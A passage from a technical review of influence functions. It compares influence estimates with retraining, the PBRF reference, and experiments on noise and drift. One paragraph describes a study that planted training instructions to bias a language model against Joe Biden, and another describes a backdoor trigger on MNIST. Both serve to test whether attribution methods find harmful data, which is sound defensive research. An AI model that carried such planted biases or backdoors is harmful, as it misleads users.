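In the first row, the influence estimate is 1.5 away from retraining but only 0.17 away from the PBRF, and that 0.17 is linearization error. The other 1.33 is all non-convergence gap, because this model has a single minimum, no damping and an exact solution. Further training accounts for 1 of that 1.33. The remaining 0.33 arises because a model at 3 is closer to the removed number than a model at 4 is, so removing that number moves it less.

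Damping (the second row) moves the influence estimate closer to the PBRF and moves both further from retraining. The PBRF and retraining coincide when training has converged and there is no damping (the last row). They also coincide for any model that is linear in its parameters, so replacing retraining with the PBRF as the target makes no difference in the cases where influence functions already worked.

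### The size of each part

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on tasks ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. For each trained network, they picked 20 training examples at random and produced every model in the sequence for each one. The runs that started from the trained parameters lasted half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original training. The cold start ran for the original number of epochs plus that half, and for the original stretch it saw the data in the same order as before, to limit random variation. They measured each part as the distance between the outputs of two successive models, averaged over the training set. A selection of the results:

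| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
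| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

A multilayer perceptron is a network of fully connected layers, here with two hidden layers. Concrete is a small regression dataset. The autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images. The transformer is a two-layer language model trained on a standard collection of English text. The models' outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

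In every network the three gaps add up to far more than the errors, but not every gap is large. AlexNet, a convolutional network, had a proximity gap smaller than its solver error. The transformer had by far the largest linearization error of any network, but even that was about a sixth of its smallest gap. The transformer's largest part was the non-convergence gap, which makes sense because Bae and colleagues stopped its training after 10 epochs to prevent overfitting. They also found that the sizes of the parts change with the network's width, the length of training, weight decay, damping and the amount of data removed.

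The MNIST perceptron's warm-start gap has a mean of 0.208 and a standard deviation of 0.732, so one or two of the 20 removals probably account for most of it. The distances are also absolute, and removing one example from thousands should barely change the PBRF. An estimate of no change might therefore also come close to the PBRF, so a linearization error of 0.000 is weak evidence that the estimates are good. The correlation between estimated and measured effects is a better test.

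### Correlations with retraining and with the PBRF

Bae and colleagues ran that test on a tenth of MNIST. They compared the change in test loss estimated by influence functions with the change under cold-start retraining, under warm-start retraining and under the PBRF. The table gives the Pearson and Spearman correlations.

| Network | Pearson, cold start | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, cold start | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, PBRF |
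|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The Pearson correlations are all above 0.8 with the PBRF and at most 0.51 with retraining. Even for ResNet-20, where the agreement with the PBRF is weakest, the difference is too large to be explained by which examples were removed. With 20 removals, the usual approximate 95% interval is 0.57 to 0.92 for the PBRF and −0.37 to 0.51 for cold-start retraining.

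The individual correlations with retraining are much less certain. An appendix table for what looks like the same perceptron gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for the cold start, although its other figures are nearly identical. Either value means the estimates failed to predict retraining, but the negative sign of −0.55 is too uncertain to interpret.

These figures are also not comparable with those of Basu and colleagues, who mostly removed the images with the highest estimated influence. Bae and colleagues removed images at random, so most of the removed images probably had low influence, and Basu and colleagues had also found poor agreement for such images. This design could therefore be expected to give a low correlation with retraining, whatever the cause.

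The two groups also disagree about how much the starting point of retraining matters. Basu and colleagues found that cold and warm starts gave similar parameters and correlations. Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start gap was often the largest of the five parts, and that changing the starting point moved the correlation from −0.55 to 0.22 for the perceptron and from 0.45 to −0.28 for VGG13.

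Differences in set-up may explain this. Bae and colleagues argue that earlier tests used strong weight decay or trained until convergence, and so shrank the warm-start and non-convergence gaps without measuring them. Their perceptrons had no weight decay. Their warm starts also lasted half as long as the original training, compared with 6% in most of the experiments by Basu and colleagues, which gave the parameters more time to drift. Similar correlations need not mean that the two kinds of retraining produced similar models. For ResNet-20 the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02, so the estimates predicted neither.

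### Is the agreement true by definition?

One objection is that Bae and colleagues built the PBRF so that the influence formula is its derivative. Removing one example in thousands changes the training weights very little, so with a smooth network and a working solver, a high correlation is nearly guaranteed. A correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF is therefore more a check on the arithmetic than a finding about influence estimates.

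This is largely right, but it applies equally to linear regression, where the estimate is also the tangent to a response function by construction. People accept it there because the response function describes retraining, which they already cared about. Some of the agreement is also an empirical result. A network's response function can curve so sharply that the tangent is useless even over a short step, and LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 shows that the ranking was not always good. Bae and colleagues also computed estimates for four perceptrons using the ordinary Hessian, which means the formula is no longer the exact derivative of the PBRF, and the Pearson correlations with the PBRF were still between 0.85 and 0.98.

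The best reply is an experiment in their appendix that doesn't use the PBRF. They continued training twice from the trained parameters, once on the full dataset and once without the example. Both runs include the effect of further training, so subtracting one set of parameters from the other should cancel it. They added the difference to the trained parameters and used the result as the reference. In the example of the mean, the two runs end at 4 and 5, and adding the difference of 1 to 3 gives 4. This is closer to the influence estimate of 3.5 than the result of ordinary retraining is.

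The table gives the Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and each reference. Bae and colleagues call the new procedure two-stage retraining.

| Dataset | Warm start | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Both stages minimise the ordinary training loss, so the definition does not guarantee that the estimates will agree with them. The improvement over the warm start is strong evidence that, in the usual test, further training hides a real signal. This evidence comes only from perceptrons, though, and it cannot be used to assess the warm-start gap because both stages begin at the trained parameters.

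### Does anyone want to know the PBRF?

The more serious objection is that influence estimates, even accurate ones, are of limited use if they answer a question people aren't asking. The owner of a document in the training data, or someone trying to explain a model's bad behavior, usually wants to know what the model would be like if it had never seen certain data. The PBRF instead starts from a model that has already learned from a training example and pushes the model away from that example.

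The model with parameters a and b learned the value of b from the second example alone. It fits that example perfectly, so the gradient of the loss on it is zero, the influence estimate is zero and the PBRF leaves the parameters unchanged. But retraining from a cold start without the example gives b = 0. Real classifiers never reach a loss of exactly zero, but large networks fit much of their training data very closely, so the PBRF may understate the effect of the examples that a network has learned best.

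The PBRF also depends on the analyst's choice of damping constant and checkpoint. Two researchers who use different damping are therefore comparing their estimates with different references, and each can report a high correlation even if their scores for the same example differ.

Bae and colleagues answer that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, never relied on exact retraining. The PBRF can serve those purposes too, as their test on mislabelled digits suggests. This is a reasonable defence of those applications, but it does not fulfil the original promise of predicting how a model would behave without particular training data.

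### The PBRF as a reference since 2022

The PBRF is useful for large models, which are impractical to retrain once per example. Sindlinger and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Grosse and colleagues with the first application of influence estimation to large language models. That paper studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues did not compare their estimates with the results of retraining, both because retraining would have taken too much compute and because, following Bae and colleagues, they did not think the estimates approximate those results. They used the PBRF to check the part of the calculation that they had changed.

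Influence functions require an inverse-Hessian-vector product, which LiSSA approximates with a separate, slow run for every test example. Grosse and colleagues replaced LiSSA with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer's curvature as a combination of two much smaller matrices and reuses them for every test example. On small regression and image datasets, they computed the PBRF for 500 random training examples by running an optimiser until it converged. They then correlated these values with the influence estimates and averaged the correlations over ten test examples. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was far faster when there were several test examples. Both matched it better than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature.

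They repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five prompts, and got the same result. They could only approximate the PBRF by running many optimiser steps, because the problem is too noisy to solve accurately at that size. So the reference was itself an estimate in the case closest to practical use.

The experiments show that EK-FAC is a good way to compute the influence formula, but they cannot show that the formula describes what training data did to the model. Grosse and colleagues say they do not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand. They expected influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear phenomena, such as the formation of complex circuits.

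Choi and colleagues also used the PBRF as a reference for removing groups of examples. They tested a logistic regression model, a perceptron on MNIST and ResNet9 on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 random groups at each removal size, they minimised the PBRF objective numerically and recorded the change in loss on 100 test examples. The PBRF is convenient for comparing estimators because one such run per group can be reused for every test example and every method. Their new estimator predicted these changes better than the standard sum of influence scores. But because they used the PBRF instead of the reweighted training loss, the result does not establish whether the new estimator is also closer to actual retraining.

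Other recent work also uses the PBRF to interpret influence scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets a score as how much the trained model's preferences respond to giving a sentence more weight, and explicitly not as a prediction of the effect of retraining without it. Dixon and colleagues use influence scores to choose examples for steering, in which a model's internal activations are changed to alter its output. They explain that the inverse of G + λI discounts directions in which a small parameter change would strongly alter the model's existing predictions. An example therefore scores highly if giving it more weight strengthens the target concept while changing little else. This property suits steering, and because steering aims to change an existing model, the objection that the PBRF starts from the trained model matters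 much less.

The reinterpretation is now common enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives the PBRF its own subsection. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* adapts the PBRF to networks that process graphs, where the change of interest is adding or deleting a connection. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same argument but use a different kind of check. They trained language models with and without all the text containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and tested whether influence scores picked out the text the models had learned it from.

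## The view that the retraining benchmark is too noisy

Bae and colleagues argue that influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining measure different things, while other researchers doubt that leave-one-out retraining measures anything reliably in a deep network. Training the same network twice on the same data gives two different models, and the difference between them can be much larger than the effect of removing one example. This noise could produce a low correlation between the estimates and the retraining results even if the estimates are good.

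### Why the effect of one example is hard to measure

Training has at least two sources of randomness, the initial weights and the shuffle that assigns examples to batches (the small groups used in each training step). Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small early difference changes every later gradient. Two runs can therefore end at different minima, with similar average losses but quite different losses on a particular test example.

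Deleting an example from a shuffled list also changes all the later batches, because every later example moves forward one place. The experiment in *LoRIF* avoids this by deleting the sequence from its original batch, which shrinks from eight sequences to seven, and leaving the other batches unchanged.

The effect of the removal itself is usually tiny, because each example contributes only 1/N of the average training loss. Epifano and colleagues note that this weight is about 0.0066 for the Iris dataset and 0.000016 for MNIST, and suggest that a first-order approximation may not have enough resolution to predict such small effects. This seems backwards, since a first-order approximation becomes more accurate as the step gets shorter, as it does in the example of the mean when there is more data. Small effects are instead hard to measure by retraining, because the variation between training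 runs need not shrink as the dataset grows.

Vary and colleagues write the output of a retrained model as its expected value over the random choices in training plus a noise term. The outputs for all test examples come from the same training run, so their noise is correlated, and averaging over many examples removes less of it than it would if the noise were independent. Influence scores are also noisy because they depend on which trained model the researcher uses to compute them.

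A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the true effects of different training examples on a test loss have standard deviation s, and randomness adds an independent error with standard deviation σ to each measured effect. Perfect estimates of the true effects would then correlate with the measurements at only about

s / √(s² + σ²)

Averaging each measurement over K repetitions divides σ by √K. The table shows the highest correlation to expect if the noise in one measurement is ten times the spread of the true effects.

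| Repetitions per removed example | Expected correlation for perfect estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.89 |

A researcher who retrains once per example in this situation would conclude that perfect estimates are useless.

### Leave-one-out effects that do not repeat

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether leave-one-out effects are at least consistent across runs. They trained a simple convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, and another on about 800 images of the handwritten letters A and B from the CoMNIST dataset. For each of 200 test images, they measured the effect of removing each training image. They then repeated the procedure with one random choice changed and correlated the two sets of effects. They did the same for influence estimates computed with the exact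 inverse of the damped Hessian, and for simpler scores such as the dot product of two gradients.

The table gives the Pearson correlations between the two sets of scores. For the columns on averages, K and Søgaard trained two separate groups of 20 models, averaged the scores within each group and correlated the averages.

| Score | MNIST, new initialisation | MNIST, new data order | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, new initialisation | CoMNIST, new data order | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
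|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.595 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence estimate | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.005 | −0.011 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.960 | 0.617 | 0.645 | 0.865 |

The leave-one-out effects from one initialisation were almost unrelated to those from another. Each measurement compared models trained with and without an image from the same starting weights, so different starting weights within a measurement do not explain the low correlations. The most influential tenth of the training images under one initialisation shared 19% of its members with the most influential tenth under another on MNIST and 12% on CoMNIST, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

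This is strong evidence that a single leave-one-out run is a poor reference, at least for these networks. K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over many models, which they call expected influence. Averaging helped the gradient dot product and most of the other simple scores. It also raised the correlation between leave-one-out effects on MNIST. The Spearman correlation reached only 0.130, however, so the agreement probably came from a few images with large effects. Averaging over twenty models was not enough on CoMNIST.

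Averaging did not improve the influence estimates. Noise in retraining cannot explain this, because computing an influence estimate involves no retraining. K and Søgaard also observed that small changes in damping changed the influence scores a lot. Averaging may have failed because the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian produced a few enormous scores, which would dominate an average of 20 scores.

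Proponents of this view have a second objection to leave-one-out retraining, which would apply even if training were deterministic. Suppose two similar training points together hold the boundary between two classes in place. Removing both moves the boundary a long way, but removing either one barely moves it because the other remains. Leave-one-out retraining therefore assigns almost no influence to each point.

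They therefore propose testing instead whether a method can find deliberately corrupted training data. They added a visual trigger to 100 MNIST images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1s, so that the network learned to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. When they averaged scores over 20 models, every method, including influence functions, ranked the corrupted images as more influential on such errors than clean ones. On CoMNIST, influence functions failed the same test. So did representer point selection, a method based on the network's last layer, even though its scores were among the most stable. Stable scores are not necessarily accurate, since a method that gave every example a fixed arbitrary score would be perfectly stable.

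### Which training examples have a measurable effect

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, argue that an average effect should be considered together with the variation around it. They treat the trained model as a draw from a probability distribution, so the leave-one-out effect of a training image on a test image is a random quantity with a mean and a variance. They then check whether the mean effect for each train-test pair is large compared with the noise.

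To keep the computation manageable, they used only 150 images from three MNIST classes and 500 images from CIFAR-10, so they could study all 135,000 train-test pairs for MNIST and all 250,000 for CIFAR-10. For each condition they sampled 50 models by training a two-layer convolutional network ten times and saving it after each of the last five epochs. The ten runs had different initialisations in one condition, and started from the same weights with only the batch order varying in the other.

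They summarised each pair with a p-value, the probability of seeing a mean effect at least as large as the observed one if the true mean effect were zero. A small p-value means the training image affects the test image consistently, and the usual threshold is 0.05. The table gives the mean p-values over all pairs. The last row comes from the same kind of network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, with a sample of 1,000 pairs.

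| Training data | What varied | Leave-one-out effect | Influence estimate | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 150 images | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, 150 images | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | Initialisation | 0.761 | 0.464 | 0.247 |

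The mean p-value for the leave-one-out effect was below 0.05 only for the small MNIST set with a fixed initialisation. Initialisation added more noise than batch order. The CIFAR-10 figure for batch order is less certain, because two other tables in the paper give 0.623 for what appears to be the same experiment.

The gradient cosine, which measures how closely two examples' gradients align in direction, had much lower p-values than the true effect. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence and warn against methods that are far more stable than the quantity they estimate.

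These p-values are only a rough gauge of noise. If no training image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The means of 0.692 and 0.761 are higher, which suggests that the test overstates the noise. This is probably because the runs with and without an image shared their initialisations, but the test's variance covers every pairing of the two sets, including pairs with different initialisations. Two other choices would make the test understate the noise. It counts all 2,500 pairings as separate samples, and it uses five models from each run, which resemble each other. The CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with about 37% test accuracy, so their test losses may have varied unusually widely between runs.

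As the MNIST training set grew from 30 to 180 images, the mean p-value for the leave-one-out effect rose and then mostly fell (0.058, 0.421, 0.714, 0.675, 0.331 and 0.374). The 1/N argument would instead suggest that noise increases steadily with the amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger datasets allow more varied batches, which adds noise at first, and that the effects later become so small that their variance falls too.

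They also conclude that larger models give noisier effects. The clearest support comes from a vision transformer, a larger type of image network, which they adapted to MNIST by training only small added layers. When only batch order varied, its mean p-value was 0.786, compared with 0.025 for the two-layer network. The evidence from a three-layer convolutional network is weaker. In the main text, they compare its mean p-value of 0.370 with the same 0.025, but the appendix lists the 0.370 under varying initialisation, where the two-layer network's mean was 0.331.

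### The advice to trust only strong signals

Nguyen and colleagues recommend using and evaluating attribution methods only on train-test pairs whose effect is large compared with the noise. Such pairs were rare for the convolutional networks. The transformer had practically none, and they think attribution is unusable in that situation.

This is sensible advice for anyone designing an evaluation, since a pair without a stable true effect cannot be used to check an estimate. But it is hard to follow in practice, because finding the stable pairs takes many retraining runs, which influence functions are supposed to make unnecessary.

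Nguyen and colleagues found that the standard deviations of influence estimates across models correlated well with those of the leave-one-out effects. The same was true of every other method they tested except the gradient cosine. A plausible reason is that a test image on which the models disagree tends to have large gradients in some of them, which makes both the estimates and the leave-one-out effects vary. Someone with several trained models could therefore get a rough idea of which training-test pairs are noisy without removing any data.

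No method's mean estimate correlated with the mean leave-one-out effect. As a result, the p-values did not match either, and pairs that looked reliable from the estimates often did not have a reliable true effect. The influence estimates did correlate considerably with the effect of taking one extra training step on an image. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the estimates describe a local change to a trained model, while retraining changes the model globally. This supports Bae and colleagues' argument at least as much as it supports the view that the benchmark is too noisy.

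### Faults in the usual test

Epifano and colleagues found faults in both the correlation coefficient and the retraining used in the standard procedure. The coefficient can be too high, as their identical scores for the Iris and MNIST networks showed. They attributed this to the relationship between the estimated and true effects not always being monotonic, but ranks ignore the size of the effects, which is enough to explain it.

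Their choice of images may have inflated the coefficient further. They removed the 40 MNIST images with the largest estimated influence in either direction. If half were helpful and half harmful, a method that got every sign right but ordered the images at random within each half would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.75. Reporting the absolute value of the coefficient also hides whether a ranking is in the right order or exactly reversed.

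Epifano and colleagues continued training from the trained parameters without one training example and recorded the test loss after every epoch. On Iris, the loss settled smoothly. On MNIST, it jumped sharply from epoch to epoch, even though the network was small. They take this to mean that the model left its minimum, which would break an assumption of the influence formula. The jumps also make the measured effect of removing the example depend on when the experimenter stops training.

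The plots do not show why the loss was unstable, because the two experiments differ in both dataset and network. They also do not show how much of the change in loss was due to removing the image. A control run that continues training on the full dataset would show this, and the two-stage retraining that Bae and colleagues tested includes one.

Epifano and colleagues say they could not determine exactly where or why the procedure breaks down, but they suspect the size of the model and dataset. They conclude that, because the validation is flawed, there is no evidence that influence estimates are inaccurate. This goes a little too far, because some of the earlier tests were less noisy than others. In Koh and Liang's network and the smallest one in Basu and colleagues' comparison, influence estimates had correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 with the results of the same kind of retraining, which would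 be very unlikely if the measurements were mostly noise.

### Influence as a change in a distribution

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues propose including the randomness of training in the definition of influence. A dataset and a training procedure determine a probability distribution over trained models, and each training run draws one model from it. The distributional influence of an example is the difference in the distribution of some measurement, such as the loss on a test image, between models trained with the example and models trained without it.

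There are several ways to measure that difference. Mean influence is the change in the average, which the linear datamodeling score already evaluates because it uses expected outputs. Variance influence is the change in how much the measurement varies between runs. Wasserstein influence measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it reflects changes in both the average and the spread.

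These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, but a different point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing that second point moved the average only modestly but made the models disagree much more with each other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random subsets of training data for two perceptrons. The most influential tenth by mean and the most influential tenth by variance shared only 8% of their members on the Concrete dataset and 11% on MNIST, close to the 10% expected by chance.

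They conclude that in the earlier tests, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". To show this, they removed single examples from Concrete and predicted the outputs of the retrained models. For individual runs, predictions and measurements had a correlation close to zero. When they averaged both over many seeds, the correlation between the averages rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 once there were hundreds. The runs with and without each example used independent seeds, so the result did not depend on matching random choices between runs.

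This experiment is the best direct evidence that a signal exists beneath the noise. However, its predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. The experiment therefore shows that leave-one-out effects can be predicted on average, at least for a small network and dataset, but not that influence functions predict them.

*f-INE* (2025) also allows for randomness, by estimating influence with a hypothesis test. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model on data that included instructions written to make it more negative about Joe Biden. The 20% of instructions with the highest f-INE scores contained more than 60% of the planted ones, compared with 44% for LESS, an existing method. This experiment tested how well the scores find harmful data, so it does not establish whether they predict the results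 of retraining.

### How influence functions emerge from the distributional view

Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect their definition to influence functions in two ways. The first starts from unrolled differentiation. Let r be the rate at which a parameter changes as z's weight in training decreases. With one parameter near a minimum, where the loss has curvature h and the loss on z has slope g, each training step with learning rate η updates r on average to

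(1 − ηh) r + ηg

The first term shrinks the accumulated change, because the rest of the data pulls the parameter back towards its old value. The second adds to the change, because z counts for less in this step too. The two balance when r = g/h, which is the influence formula H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) for a single parameter.

In the example of the mean, removing the 10 gives h = 2 and g = −12. With a learning rate of 0.25 and the parameter already at its best value of 4, r goes from 0 to −3, −4.5 and −5.25, approaching −6. Multiplying by 1/N = 1/4 gives the same estimated change of −1.5 as before. Unrolled differentiation therefore converges to the influence estimate when training runs long enough.

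With many parameters and random batches, the same result holds under the following conditions:

- The loss is smooth, and the parameters and r stay bounded during training.
- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough for training to reach a minimum.
- Training ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions, r should grow without limit.
- The gradient of the loss on z has no component along directions in which the training loss is flat.
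- The curvature in the other directions is not arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near a minimum, training converges quickly enough.

The conditions do not include convexity or a unique minimum, so they are much weaker than those of the classical derivation. The theorem does not determine the part of r along flat directions, which influence functions ignore, but in the experiments this part had hardly any effect on the outputs.

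The conditions are still idealised, since engineers often stop training before convergence and while the learning rate is above zero. Late in training on the Concrete dataset, the changes predicted by influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from unrolled differentiation, but the agreement was weaker earlier in training. Smaller learning rates improved it.

The second connection models training as a draw from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of ending at parameters θ is proportional to exp(−β × loss). A large β concentrates the models at the lowest values of the loss. In the limit of large β, and for a small enough change in z's weight, shifting every model by its influence estimate turns the original distribution into the reweighted one at least as well as any other smooth shift. This result assumes that z's loss is the same at every global minimum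 and that training follows the Boltzmann distribution, which strictly describes only a related algorithm that adds extra noise to each step.

Both results support training several models on the full dataset and adding 1/N times the influence estimate to each, which gives an approximate sample of the models that training without z would produce. In experiments, this worked better for some properties than for others. Influence functions found MNIST examples whose removal reduced the variance of a measurement. But when Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets by their effect on the variance, only unrolled differentiation did well, and every version of influence functions fell short.

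### Disagreement that noise does not explain

Noise in the retraining benchmark lowers the correlation for good and bad estimates alike, so a low correlation under heavy noise is weak evidence against influence functions and no evidence for them. To find out whether noise is the cause, researchers have to reduce it by averaging over more retraining runs and see whether the correlation rises. If noise is the only problem, the correlation should approach 1 as the number of runs grows. If it levels off well below 1, the estimates are wrong or estimate something other than what retraining measures.

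The best test of this in a deep network suggests that noise explains only part of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the pairs with a consistent leave-one-out effect. The correlation between the mean effects and the estimates was higher than for all pairs but still weak, while the estimation methods still agreed strongly with one another. Ten training runs per condition would have left some noise even in these pairs, so noise may also account for some of the remaining disagreement.

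One such cause is the effect of further training, which Bae and colleagues cancelled with their two-stage retraining. That effect shifts the loss in a consistent direction, so averaging over seeds would not remove it.

In the model with parameters a and b, a disagreement can remain even with unlimited retraining. If b starts at a random value, removing the second example changes the distribution of b from a single point at 1 to the distribution of starting values, while the influence estimate is zero in every run. This is consistent with the theorems about distributions, which concern a slight reduction in an example's weight. Any weight above zero still brings b to 1 if training lasts long enough, so only complete removal changes the outcome. Averaging over more seeds would measure this difference more precisely but would not reduce it.

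## The view that influence estimates hold only for a short stretch of training

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) removed the randomness of training by fixing the seeds, so that two runs saw the same batches in the same order. They found that influence estimates still lost their accuracy after a limited number of further training steps. They conclude that an estimate can at most predict the result of a short fine-tuning run, and that testing it against retraining from scratch is a mistake.

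### Five assumptions

Schioppa and colleagues looked for the cause among five assumptions that seem doubtful in deep networks. One concerns TracIn, which estimates influence by summing dot products of gradients at saved checkpoints. With a single checkpoint, TracIn is the gradient dot product and needs no Hessian.

| Assumption | Problem in deep networks | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is convex, so each weight for an example gives one model | Training can end at many different points, including saddle points | Follow only the solution close to the trained parameters |
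| The Hessian has a stable inverse | Most eigenvalues are close to zero | Keep the parameters fixed along the flat directions |
| The path of training does not matter | Retraining may not reach the nearby solution | Differentiate through the training steps |
| The effects of separate steps simply add up (TracIn) | A change at one step alters the gradients at all later steps | Add the missing term |
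| The final parameters respond linearly to a small change in weight | Two runs drift apart as training continues | None, except to limit the number of steps |

A theorem extends the classical influence formula to non-convex losses. If the Hessian at the trained parameters has no zero eigenvalues, then for a small enough ε there is exactly one nearby point where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the trained parameters. The derivative of that point with respect to ε is the classical formula, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), so the formula has a definite meaning even in a non-convex network whose training has not finished. The path of training still matters because the theorem does not show that training on the reweighted loss would lead to that point.

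They recommend approximating the inverse Hessian using only the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values. The usual damping may be far too small to offset the negative eigenvalues. In their image network, the regularisation was about 0.0001 and the most negative eigenvalue was about −5.

### Why two runs drift apart

Take a network with one parameter and train it twice from the same checkpoint on the same batches, giving example z an extra weight ε in one of the runs. Let d be the difference between the parameters of the two runs. As in unrolled differentiation, each training step changes d to about

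(1 − ηh)d − ηεg

with η, h and g again standing for the learning rate, the curvature of the training loss and the slope of the loss on z. The term ηhd arises because two runs at different points get different gradients even from the data they share.

If the loss curves upwards and the learning rate is not too large, d settles, as it did near a minimum. If the loss curves downwards, the factor 1 − ηh is above 1 and d grows exponentially. With η = 0.1 and h = −0.5, the factor is 1.05, so an early difference grows about 130-fold over 100 steps.

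An influence estimate treats d as proportional to ε. This works while the curvature is roughly the same along both runs. Once the runs are far apart, they are on different parts of the loss surface, and the slope of d at ε = 0 no longer predicts d. TracIn leaves out the term ηhd, so it misses both the exponential growth of d and its settling.

Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper bound on the drift for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps directly against the gradient of each batch. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, the distance between the two runs is at most

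CεS(1 + exp(2AS))

where C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move.

This bound is consistent with fading but does not prove it. It would also apply to the model that fits a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 10. If two runs start at 4 and one of them drops the 10, they end at 4 and 2 and are never more than 2 apart, although the bound grows without limit. For any fixed length of training, the bound is proportional to ε, so the linear approximation can still work if the change in weight is small enough. Because of the exponential factor, the largest change that works may shrink quickly as training goes on, but experiments are needed to show whether it does in a real network.

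### The fading experiments

Schioppa and colleagues mainly studied two networks. They fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative, and they trained a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10.

They first measured how far the parameters drifted apart when training continued from an intermediate checkpoint with and without extra weight ε on 16 training examples. The distance grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the logarithm of the distance rose linearly, with a slope between 30 and 130 depending on ε. At the learning rate of 0.00001 they used for BERT, a slope of 130 would double the distance about every 530 steps. If the response were linear in ε, a larger ε would raise the line without changing its slope, so the variation in slope suggests that the linear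 approximation was failing.

To test the influence estimates directly, they then picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples and computed an influence score for each of the 512 pairs at the starting checkpoint. For each training example, they continued training with 1/100 of its loss subtracted at every step, and compared the test losses with those of an ordinary continued run. At each step, they computed the Pearson correlation between the scores and the measured changes in test loss. They repeated this 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet, with different examples.

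For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high, peaking at about 0.3 with TracIn, but it took longer to disappear. The correlation also faded for T5 and for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which had a high peak like BERT's. A later BERT checkpoint gave the same pattern, and combining three checkpoints in TracIn did not help.

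The design rules out two explanations for the disagreement. Subtracting an ordinary continued run cancels the effect of further training, as in the two-stage retraining of Bae and colleagues, and the fixed batch order removes most of the noise that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The Hessian-based estimates had no predictive power at any step when computed with the conjugate gradient method, which assumes a positive-definite Hessian, so Schioppa and colleagues switched to the conjugate residual method, which does not need that assumption.

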